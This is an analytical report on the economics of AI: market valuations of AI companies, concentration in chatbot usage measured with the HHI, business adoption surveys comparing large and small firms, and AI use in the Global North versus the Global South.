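A company's market value is what investors would pay for its future profits. In the simplest model,

value = D / (r − g)

where D is the cash the company will pay out next year, r is the yearly return investors require and g is the rate at which they expect payouts to grow. A company that will pay out $10 billion, with r at 9% and g at 5%, is worth $250 billion. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4%, its value drops to $200 billion. It has lost a fifth of its value before losing a single customer.

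Z.ai's valuation has been extreme relative to its revenue. After it released its GLM-5.2 model, its market value briefly passed $127 billion, or about 1,200 times its 2025 revenue of $106 million, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its listing was about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Z.ai's shares later fell by 40% in two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

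Z.ai's fall also shows why wider access to AI can lower share prices. When a rival offers an equally good model at a lower price, customers gain but investors expect smaller profits. High share prices suggest that investors expect a company either to keep competitors away or to sell much more in future. Share prices do not show whether a company could influence an election or refuse a government's request.

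### The largest companies' share of the stock market

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies, weighted by market value. The ten largest made up a little over a quarter of it at the end of 2020, about a quarter at the end of 2022 and about 40% at the end of 2025. They earned roughly a third of its profits in 2025. Dividing each group's share of value by its share of profits shows how much investors were paying:

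(40 / 33) / (60 / 67) ≈ 1.35

Investors paid about 35% more for each dollar of profit at the top ten than at the other companies. If they had paid the same price for every dollar of profit, the ten would have made up 33% of the index instead of 40%. Most of the concentration in value therefore reflected profits the companies were already making, and the rest reflected expectations.

AI accounts for only part of the ten largest companies' share of the index. The ten largest already held about a quarter when ChatGPT appeared, thanks to phones, software, online shopping and advertising. AI explains at most the 15-point rise between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, and its actual contribution is smaller because technology shares were recovering from a slump in 2022 and the older businesses kept growing. Nvidia is the clearest case of profit from AI. Its net income rose from $4.3 billion in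 the financial year ending January 2021 to about $120 billion in the year ending January 2026, mostly because of data centre chips.

Some of the reported profits come from rising AI valuations. When a developer's value rises, a company that owns part of it can record a gain without selling anything. Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, valued its stake at $74 billion in an April 2026 filing, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's private holdings, chiefly its Anthropic shares, added $62.9 billion to its profits between January and September 2026, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake. Counting these gains as ordinary profit makes the largest companies' share of earnings look higher and their stock look cheaper. A fall in Anthropic's valuation would reverse part of this effect.

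The S&P 500 also leaves out much of the industry. OpenAI, which investors recently valued at $1.25 trillion, has no listed shares, and Anthropic had none until November 2026. Until then, the index reflected the value of the two leading developers mainly through Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet.

AI shares fell heavily in autumn 2026. The PHLX index of chip companies fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters attributed the sell-off on 5 November to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. On 4 December, Nvidia fell another 8% and CoreWeave 12%. Forlini links the day's losses to the report on OpenAI's revenue and to a Senate hearing about Nvidia. But Anthropic's shares barely moved that day and stood 45% above their offer price.

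The fall in share prices left ownership of chips unchanged, but it can still change who controls AI later, because it makes it harder for companies that depend on outside money to grow. OpenAI was already struggling to raise $20 billion, although it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Google and Amazon can pay for data centres with money from their other businesses, so a long slump could strengthen them relative to OpenAI even while their own share prices fall.

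Many people own a small part of these companies. About 58% of American families held shares in 2022, directly or through funds and pensions, but the richest 10% held close to 90% of the value. Small investors also have less say than they once did. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Among technology companies going public in 2025, 15 out of 31 had more than one class.

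## Which chatbots people use: web traffic and app data

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them, so companies' financial accounts are a poor guide to which ones people choose. According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), ChatGPT had 35 million consumer subscribers in July 2025 and nearly 800 million weekly users in August, so fewer than 5% of users were paying.

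Analysts estimate each chatbot's share of consumer use from website visits, the number of app users, or company announcements. Their estimates of ChatGPT's share in 2026 range from 38% to 80%, depending on what they counted.

| What the analyst counted | Place and month in 2026 | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of mobile apps | United States, April | 38% |
| Users of apps and websites | World, May | 46% |
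| Visitors to seven websites | World, September | 48% |
| Visits to the same websites | World, October | 57% |
| Daily users of mobile apps | World, February | 57% |
| Clicks from chatbots to other websites | World, September | 80% |

### Visits, users and announcements

The web analytics company Similarweb estimates how often people open each chatbot's website. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a monthly report from the marketing agency Momentic, converts these estimates into shares for seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek, SpaceXAI's Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot.

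Traffic shares based on visits count repeat visits, so a chatbot whose users return more often has a larger share. In September 2026, ChatGPT's web visitors averaged twelve visits each, while Gemini's and Claude's averaged eight or nine. Counting each site's visitors only once lowers ChatGPT's share that month from 57% to 48%.

Sensor Tower also counts people rather than visits, and it tracks apps as well as websites. Its *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that ChatGPT's share of users fell below half for the first time in March 2026. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's figures for May as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. These are close to the shares of web visitors, so much of the difference between the two best-known figures for ChatGPT, 46% and 57%, probably comes from how often its users return.

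A third company, Apptopia, estimates daily users of chatbots' mobile apps. Its best-known finding is that ChatGPT's share of these users fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reported these figures as ChatGPT's share of the app market, but *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026) specifies that they cover only the United States. In February 2026, ChatGPT had 42% of daily users in the United States and 57% worldwide, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

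Estimates of ChatGPT's share of American chatbot app users differ between sources. Apptopia put it at 38% in April 2026, while Similarweb's figures for May, as reproduced by Momentic, put it at 61%. Apptopia counts daily users and Similarweb probably counts monthly ones, but that should make Apptopia's figure higher, because people open ChatGPT more often than its rivals. The estimates more likely differ because the companies observe different samples of phones. Trends within one company's data are therefore better evidence than any single estimate.

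Developers know their own user numbers exactly but choose what to publish. OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, and Google's parent company reported 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app in July. Weekly users also count as monthly users, so ChatGPT had at least 1.2 billion monthly users, or at least 56% of the two products' combined total. Shares of the whole market can't be calculated this way because Anthropic publishes no current figure. Outside estimates sometimes conflict with the companies' announcements. Nolan cites an estimate that ChatGPT had 810 million monthly users in late 2025, but Muppidi, in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*, reported more weekly users than that for the same period.

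The 80% in the table comes from Statcounter, whose tracking code runs on other companies' websites. The figure appears to measure how often chatbots send people to those sites, which depends heavily on how a chatbot displays links. In May 2026 OpenAI replaced footnote-style citations with clickable brand names, and the proportion of ChatGPT's referrals that went to company homepages rose from under 30% to over 60%, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Statcounter's figure for ChatGPT fell from 80% to 52% between September and October, while ChatGPT's share of web visits changed by less than a percentage point.

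### How far concentration fell

Web visits provide the longest consistent series. The January 2025 row below uses Similarweb's visit counts, and the other rows use Momentic's shares. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) covers all seven chatbots.

| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 84.0% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 6.1% | 7,141 | 1.4 |
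| October 2025 | 73.1% | 14.0% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 5,577 | 1.8 |
| January 2026 | 64.5% | 23.3% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4,737 | 2.1 |
| April 2026 | 54.7% | 27.4% | 8.2% | 4.1% | 3,839 | 2.6 |
| October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3.5% | 3,968 | 2.5 |

For October 2026 the calculation is

56.6² + 24.7² + 11.7² + 3.5² + 1.9² + 0.8² + 0.7² = 3,968

The index fell by 44% in 21 months but is still more than twice the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. ChatGPT's share alone contributes 3,204 points. The three largest chatbots had 96% of visits in January 2025 and 93% in October 2026, so nearly all of the change took place among the leaders.

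The starting point is slightly uncertain. The January 2025 list includes Meta's chatbot site and omits Copilot, though both had very little traffic. Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data* reports that Similarweb's own tracker gave ChatGPT 86% at that time, which would contribute 7,396 points by itself. Counting more sites lowers the leader's share. For August 2025, Similarweb put ChatGPT at 69% in a survey of AI tools that included Google's AI Studio, a site for developers, but ChatGPT's share is 79% when calculated from Similarweb's visit counts for the seven chatbots alone.

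The market is also above the threshold on other measures. The three shares Sensor Tower reports for May 2026 contribute 3,026 points to the index, without counting smaller chatbots, and Apptopia's American figures for April give at least 2,248. For web visits, the index was about 4,460 in the United States in October. In September it was about 5,030 in Britain and 3,960 in Italy, where Gemini narrowly leads.

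ChatGPT lost share of chatbot web traffic without losing many visits. It had between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits in every month from July 2025 to October 2026. In the year to October 2026, Gemini's visits more than doubled and Claude's grew sixfold. Some of ChatGPT's growth also moved to its app, which web data don't cover. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5 times in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled.

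Chatbot use is more concentrated by time spent than by number of users. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's users spent an average of about 215 minutes a month with it, compared with 120 for Claude's users and 100 for Gemini's. Multiplying these averages by the May shares of users gives ChatGPT 71% of the time spent on the three.

The fall in concentration stopped in spring 2026. ChatGPT's share of visits reached its lowest point, 53.7%, in May and then partly recovered. Gemini's share has fallen every month since June. Claude gained almost two percentage points in October, but the HHI was still slightly higher than in April.

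### Using several chatbots

Most people seem to use only one chatbot. This matters because someone who already uses two can easily drop one, which limits how much money or personal data either company can demand. About 20% of ChatGPT's weekly web users also use Gemini in the same week, according to a16z research reported in The Decoder's *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market where ChatGPT leads*. Apptopia found early in 2026 that one in five AI users had several apps, but its *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), published in July, reports that 86% of people use just one. App data could miss a person who uses one chatbot on a phone and another on a work computer. By contrast, in a16z's survey of 100 chief information officers, 81% of companies used models from at least three families.

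People can also switch chatbots without using two at once. In early March 2026, after OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined one, uninstalls of the ChatGPT app peaked at about 200% above their average. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT for five days. Huang thinks many people who left ChatGPT moved to Claude. Apptopia attributes Claude's growth more to a better product and advertising, because Claude had been gaining since late January. The share of users Claude lost over Apptopia's measurement period also fell, from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026.

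ChatGPT lost only 25%, the lowest rate of any app in that comparison. Most of its users stay, although they could leave. Switching away from Gemini may become harder now that it can draw on a user's Gmail, photos and YouTube activity, because a rival without those connections would give less personal answers.

### The advantage of owning the phone and the search box

Between January 2025 and October 2026, Gemini's share of chatbot web visits rose by 19 percentage points and Claude's rose by 10. Gemini, the largest gainer, belongs to Google, which already runs the leading search engine, the Chrome browser and the Android phone system. Google also owns part of Anthropic, Claude's developer, so it has a financial interest in both of ChatGPT's main challengers.

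Gemini has grown partly through default placement, which means putting a product where people will meet it without looking for it. Twice as many American Android users reached Gemini through features of the phone's operating system as through its own app, according to Sensor Tower figures in Tech Digest's *ChatGPT growth slows as Google's Gemini accelerates*. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a 95% overlap between the users of ChatGPT and Google, so Google can offer Gemini to nearly all of ChatGPT's users without paying to find them.

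Better products also contributed to Gemini's growth. Google's chief executive credited the Gemini 3 model with some of it, and Nolan also points to the popularity of Gemini's image generator. Gemini's share has fallen since June even though Google still places it in Android and Search, which suggests that placement alone does not keep people using it.

Microsoft's Copilot is stronger evidence of the same limit. It comes with Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft's office software, yet its website has 0.7% of visits. Its American visits roughly doubled in spring 2026, but about two-thirds of them ended after a single page, and Momentic suspects that another Microsoft product was sending people there. From March to July, the Copilot app lost 84% of its daily American users, according to Apptopia. Many people use Copilot inside other Microsoft programs, but web and app data don't capture that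 use.

Meta has had more success. It places Meta AI inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger, and also offers it as a separate app. By September 2026 that app had 17.7% of daily American users, just ahead of Gemini's 17.2%. Apptopia had left Meta AI out of its American figures earlier in the year, which probably explains part of Gemini's drop from about 25% in April.

Gemini's rise gives ChatGPT's users a serious alternative and lowers the HHI for chatbots. But it also extends Google's existing control over how people find information, which an index of chatbots alone doesn't measure.

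### Built-in assistants and separate national markets

The largest gap in these data is AI inside products people already use. By mid-2026, Google showed AI-written summaries above the results of more than 43% of American searches. Similarweb found that these summaries kept spreading, while use of AI Mode, a conversational form of search that people have to choose, levelled off and began to decline. If reading a summary counted as using an AI assistant, Google might well have more users than OpenAI.

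Estimates of total use also depend on what is counted. Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, describes a report that no longer compares AI with search engines because the comparison cannot be made reliably. The report's total of 76 billion sessions a month is about seven times the visits to the seven chatbot websites, though sessions and visits may not be equivalent. Meta said that Meta AI had a billion monthly users in 2025, but Epoch AI could not tell how many of them had opened it by accident.

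China is largely a separate market. DeepSeek has 73% of Chinese visits to the seven websites, but those seven don't include Alibaba's Qwen or ByteDance's Doubao, which is larger than DeepSeek in China. a16z's research places Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi at the top of the Chinese market. In Russia, DeepSeek competes with ChatGPT and two local assistants, GigaChat and Alice. Alice comes with Yandex's browser, which had 71 million monthly users in January 2026. a16z attributes the rise of Russian products to sanctions. A worldwide share for ChatGPT combines countries where it leads easily with countries where local companies lead.

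These omissions could change whether the world market counts as highly concentrated. Suppose the seven websites account for only a fraction (1 − u) of all chatbot use, and many tiny products share the rest. The index would then be

HHI = 3,968 × (1 − u)²

and would fall below 1,800 once u passed 33%. The missing products could easily be that large together. But several of them, including Doubao, Meta AI and Google's search summaries, are far from tiny, and their own squared shares would push the index back up.

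## Large and small firms: what business surveys show

Web and app data measure how many people use AI, so they reveal little about which businesses do. Surveys of businesses by statistical offices in the United States and Europe show that AI use is much higher at large firms than at small ones and has grown at both.

The main American source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses a year, splits them into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business is surveyed every 12 weeks. Answering is voluntary. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that about 117,000 businesses, or one in ten, responded between November 2025 and February 2026.

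The bureau weights the answers so that states, industries and size groups count in their true proportions. Weighting cannot correct the error that arises if businesses that use AI are more or less willing to answer than those that don't. If nine in ten businesses don't answer, and their rate of AI use is five percentage points lower than among those that do, the published figure is 4.5 points too high.

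The survey also leaves out two groups that matter for claims about AI and small business. It covers only businesses with employees, so it misses people who work alone. Until July 2026, the bureau also used a sample drawn from a 2023 register, which could not include firms founded later.

### From 3.7% to 25%

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The figure was about 10% in autumn 2025. That November the US Census Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to about 17%. The two series cannot be joined, because most of the jump came from the new wording.

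Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that one Census economist opposed the change in the survey's wording because it meant starting the record again. Ramp's own economist supported it, since a firm that uses AI in hiring or accounting is using AI too. Adoption had already started growing faster under the old wording. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg estimates that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024, although he chose that date by searching the data for a break.

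Under the new question, the rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. It then rose faster, reaching 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Firms had predicted the early part of this rise well. TechInformed reports that just over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

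The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in response to an executive order. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%. With about 20,000 answers per survey, sampling error alone could produce differences of that size, so the new name has had no visible effect.

### Use by size

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports spring 2026 AI use rates of 37% among firms with 250 or more employees, 32% among firms with 100 to 249, and under 20% among firms with four or fewer. Between December and May, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

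Small firms have moved since then. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026:

| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Part of the difference between large and small firms is built into the question. A firm counts as a user if any part of it uses AI, and a large firm has more parts. If each of n departments independently has a probability p of using AI, the probability that the firm answers yes is

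1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a survey counts a firm as an AI user if any of its departments uses AI, and each department independently has a 10% chance of doing so. A firm with one department then has a 10% chance of being counted, and a firm with 20 departments has an 88% chance. Departments of the same firm influence one another, so the real effect is smaller, but it always favours large firms. Allen (2026) adds in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, that AI may matter less to a large firm counted as a user than to a small one.

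### Why 18% of firms becomes 32%

Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms had 32% of all employees, whether or not those employees used AI themselves.

The table combines Allen's figures for the distribution of firms and jobs with the October rates to show where the difference comes from. It uses a simple average for the four smallest groups.

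| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The overall AI adoption rate is 23% when each size group is weighted by its share of firms and 34% when weighted by its share of jobs. Firms with 250 or more employees contribute less than half a percentage point to the first figure and 23 points to the second.

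The very largest employers must have used AI at a much higher rate than other firms with 250 or more employees. About 30% of firms in that size group used AI that winter. If the very largest had used it no more than the rest, smaller firms would have needed a rate of about 35% to bring the weighted average up to 32%, and theirs was far lower. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

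*AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer than 6% of American firms used any of five AI technologies in 2018, while the employment-weighted rate was just over 18%. Weighting tripled the rate in 2018 but less than doubled it in 2025, which suggests that AI use has become less confined to the biggest employers. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked about different technologies, and generative AI needs far less investment than the robots and machine vision on the 2018 list.

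### Why other surveys report up to 90%

| Source | Whom it covers | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26 | US firms with employees | 18% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Ramp's US customers, by payments | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | 69% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | US executives, weighted by employment | 78% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Respondents in 97 countries | Nearly 90% |

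The consultancy McKinsey based its figure on 1,719 people's reports about their own organisations. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that 36% of them worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and that an organisation counted as an AI user if it regularly used AI in a single business function. The sample thus leans towards organisations with many departments, which have more chances to meet that threshold.

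Allen thinks most of the gap between the Census figure and the 78% comes from differences in who gets surveyed. Other causes may contribute. The Census Bureau's original question was meant to capture substantial use, and firms that remember it may still leave out trivial uses. Around a tenth of Census respondents answer "do not know", and excluding them would raise the Census figure from 18% to about 20%. Executives may also feel pressure to report that they use AI.

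Payment data are not subject to that pressure, but they have a sampling problem. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but the underlying index covers only Ramp's customers and misses businesses that use free tools.

Surveys aimed at small firms can be just as misleading. Steidler's *Small Business Doubling Down on AI* cites a lobby group's finding that 88% of small businesses use AI tools. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) got 61% from a survey of about 2,000 small and medium-sized firms, but it found them through online platforms and acknowledged that they were more digital than most. Official surveys put the 2025 rate much lower, at 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones, according to Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI*.

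### How deeply firms use it

Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms using AI had it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed in the winter survey. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%).

They also asked whether workers used AI for their tasks, and 23% of firms said yes. Only 18% reported using AI in a business function, so at least 5% of firms had workers who used AI but did not count themselves as adopters. Even this figure depends on the person responding for the firm knowing what colleagues do. Allen doubts that such hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report high rates themselves.

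European surveys that count light use also find that most use is shallow. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) found that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, mostly in limited or experimental ways. The rate was 64% at firms with 20 to 49 employees and more than 80% at those with 1,000 or more, a much smaller gap than in official surveys. In a euro-area study reported in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), only 7% of firms described their use as significant. Small firms look nearly level with large ones when surveys count almost any use, but this does not mean they get as much out of AI.

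### Europe and the OECD

European statistical offices survey firms with at least ten employees every year. The share of these firms using AI in the European Union rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). National results for 2026 show further growth, from 26% to 37% in Germany, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and by 17 points to 55% in Finland, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

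The table gives rates for small firms (10 to 49 employees), medium-sized firms (50 to 249) and large firms.

| Place and year | Small | Medium | Large | Gap, large − small | Ratio, large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2023 | 6.4% | 13% | 30.4% | 24 points | 4.8 |
| EU, 2024 | 11% | 21% | 41% | 30 points | 3.7 |
| OECD, 2023 | 7% | 13.6% | 30.4% | 23 points | 4.3 |
| OECD, 2025 | 17.5% | 29.5% | 52.1% | 35 points | 3.0 |
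| Ireland, 2025 | 17.2% | 28.6% | 57.7% | 41 points | 3.4 |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15.3% | 28.8% | 62.9% | 48 points | 4.1 |

The EU rates are from the statistical office Eurostat, as reported in TechRound and Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026*. The OECD rates come from ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*. The Irish rates come from Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, and the Latvian rates from Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). Many countries belong to both the EU and the OECD, so the two averages are not independent.

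The divide is much narrower in the United States. ISED's *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, a Canadian government publication, reproduces OECD ratios of AI use at larger firms to AI use at smaller ones in the G7 countries. The ratio is lowest in the United States, at 1.67, and highest in Italy, at 4.72. It is close to 2 in Britain, Canada and Japan, nearer to 3 in Germany and nearer to 4 in France. National surveys define AI differently, which probably accounts for some of this range.

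### Are the smallest firms catching up?

The US SBA Office of Advocacy's *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025) reported that AI use among firms with fewer than 250 employees had risen from 6.3% to 8.8% in six months, compared with an earlier rate of 11.1% at larger firms. It estimated that small businesses were about a year behind.

That comparison used the old question and a short, unusual period. In summer 2025 the measured rate at large firms dipped from about 14% to 12%, just after the Census Bureau replaced its entire sample, so the dip may partly reflect a change in which firms answered. Under the new question, the average rate at large firms rose from about 30% in the first six surveys to 40.7% in the latest six, while the rate for all firms rose from 17.9% to 23.3%. The gap grew from 12 to 17 percentage points, and the ratio stayed at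 about 1.7.

Across the OECD, the AI adoption rate of small firms rose by a factor of 2.5 between 2023 and 2025, while that of large firms rose by a factor of 1.7. The gap between them still widened in percentage points. Medium-sized firms in 2025 had not quite reached the large firms' 2023 rate, which puts them a little over two years behind, and small firms were further behind.

The claim that the smallest firms have overtaken mid-sized ones was once true. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) fitted trends to the year from September 2023 and found that firms with one to four employees had the second-highest rate of AI use among seven size groups. Their use rose from 4.6% to 5.8%, while most firms with 5 to 99 employees stayed between 3% and 4%. *Census Data Shows Smallest Firms Leading Small-Business AI Adoption* later presented these figures as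 new.

By October 2026 the smallest firms had dropped to fifth of seven size classes in AI use. They were still one or two percentage points ahead of firms with 5 to 19 employees, but more than four points behind those with 50 to 99. The new question probably contributed to the drop, because mid-sized firms are more likely to have the personnel and accounting departments that the old wording did not cover. But even under the old question, AI use had been growing twice as fast at the largest firms as at the smallest.

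### Does AI change which firms win?

Few businesses report that AI has changed their employment so far. When the Census Bureau asked in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for firms of different sizes. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

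Firms that use AI tend to perform better. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using it in more functions and tasks reported stronger commercial performance. But successful firms have more money to spend on new tools, and good managers may both adopt AI early and run the rest of the business well. In a presentation titled *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Jarmin (2026), a senior Census official, warns that such surveys can hardly establish what AI caused.

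A causal claim needs a comparison group that would have fared like the adopters if nobody had adopted AI. Giving AI tools to randomly chosen firms creates one. Introducing the tools at different times in different firms can also work, provided the order was unrelated to the firms' prospects and the firms had been growing at similar rates beforehand. None of the adoption surveys uses either method.

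Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, goes a step beyond simple correlation with a fixed-effects model. In its basic form, this is

productivityᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + β × AI useᵢₜ + error

where aᵢ captures whatever is permanently different about unit i, such as an industry in one country, and bₜ captures whatever affected all units in year t. The estimate of β therefore comes from changes over time within each unit. Colajanni finds a positive β, especially for image recognition and process automation. The method removes the advantage of industries that were always productive. It cannot rule out that a third factor, such as a wave of investment, raised both AI use and productivity in the same years, or that rising productivity paid for the AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that AI use "is leading to small business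 job growth". The Chamber lobbies for business, and growing firms may simply be more likely to adopt.

The gap in adoption may affect sales concentration less than it seems. Suppose firms with 250 or more employees make half of an industry's sales, and AI raises every adopter's sales by 10%. At the October adoption rates, the large firms' sales would grow by 4.1% and the other firms' by about 2.3%, raising the large firms' share from 50% to 50.4%. If AI instead raised large adopters' sales by 20% and other adopters' by 10%, the share would reach 51.4%. AI could still concentrate an industry heavily if a handful of firms gained far more than the rest, but a survey that records only whether each firm uses AI would not detect this. Allen concludes that adoption rates alone cannot settle whether AI favours the largest firms or helps small ones compete.

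### Start-ups and one-person businesses

New firms are where AI could do the most to spread economic power, and young firms use it more than older ones. Yotzov and colleagues found this in combined data from all four countries, and the euro-area study found particularly high use at firms founded around or after late 2022. Allen cites research by Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas that found a jump in the formation of AI-related businesses in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. The timing suggests that ChatGPT prompted the jump. However, these businesses were built around AI, so the jump does not show whether AI made it easier to start other kinds of business, such as a bakery or a law practice.

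*The Main Street AI Paradox*, from the Association for Enterprise Opportunity, draws on a 2025 survey of American business owners with fewer than ten employees and finds that solo operators are among the least likely to adopt generative AI. The JPMorganChase Institute concludes that lower entry costs have widened small firms' access to AI, but that a lack of skills and trust may still hold back adoption.

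Measuring firm size by number of employees could become misleading. If AI lets three people do work that once took thirty, their firm drops from the middle size classes to the smallest, however much it sells. A growing number of small firms with high AI use could then mean that more people have a chance to compete, or that the same sales now support fewer jobs. Researchers would need data on each firm's sales to distinguish the two, but the Census survey records only whether business is going up or down.

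## How use is spread across people and countries: usage logs and household surveys

Surveys of firms miss chatbot use at home and provide little information about which workers use chatbots. Researchers who study individual users rely on usage logs or household surveys. Usage logs are a company's automatic records of what its users did. They can cover millions of people and do not depend on memory, but they cover only one company's users and rarely include income or education. A household survey can use a sample that resembles the whole population, but people may forget what they used or not realise that it was AI.

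Usage logs and household surveys can give very different estimates of how many people use AI. Misra and colleagues estimated from Microsoft's logs that 26% of working-age Americans used AI in early 2025. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that about 55% did in August 2025, based on the Real-Time Population Survey, their online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64.

### Rich and poor countries

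Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period, and compares the Global North (the wealthy industrial countries) with the Global South (the rest). The first three rows below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last from a report on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

| Period | World | North | South | Gap | Ratio |
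|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The gap in AI adoption between the Global North and the Global South has widened in every period in percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates has barely changed. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), subtitled "A Widening Digital Divide", reports that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the North as in the South. This is true in percentage points, since the North gained 1.8 and the South 1.0, but both grew by about 8% relative to where they started.

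A widening gap in points is normal early in the spread of a technology. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle, so a group that starts earlier pulls away at first even if the other group later follows exactly the same path. The odds ratio allows for this. If N and S are the two percentages, then

odds ratio = N × (100 − S) / (S × (100 − N))

This measure stays constant when both groups move along logistic (S-shaped) curves at the same speed. It rose from 1.97 in early 2025 to 2.09 in the second quarter of 2026, so the South started later and is also moving along the curve slightly more slowly.

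The South's latest rate is still well below the North's rate in early 2025, so the South is more than a year behind. At its latest pace of 0.8 points a quarter, it would reach that level in the second half of 2028, more than three years after the North did.

Nearly 70% of AI users nevertheless live in the South, because the North has only about a fifth of the world's working-age people. We can infer that fraction from the world rate, which is the average of the two regional rates weighted by population. The South also accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in users since early 2025.

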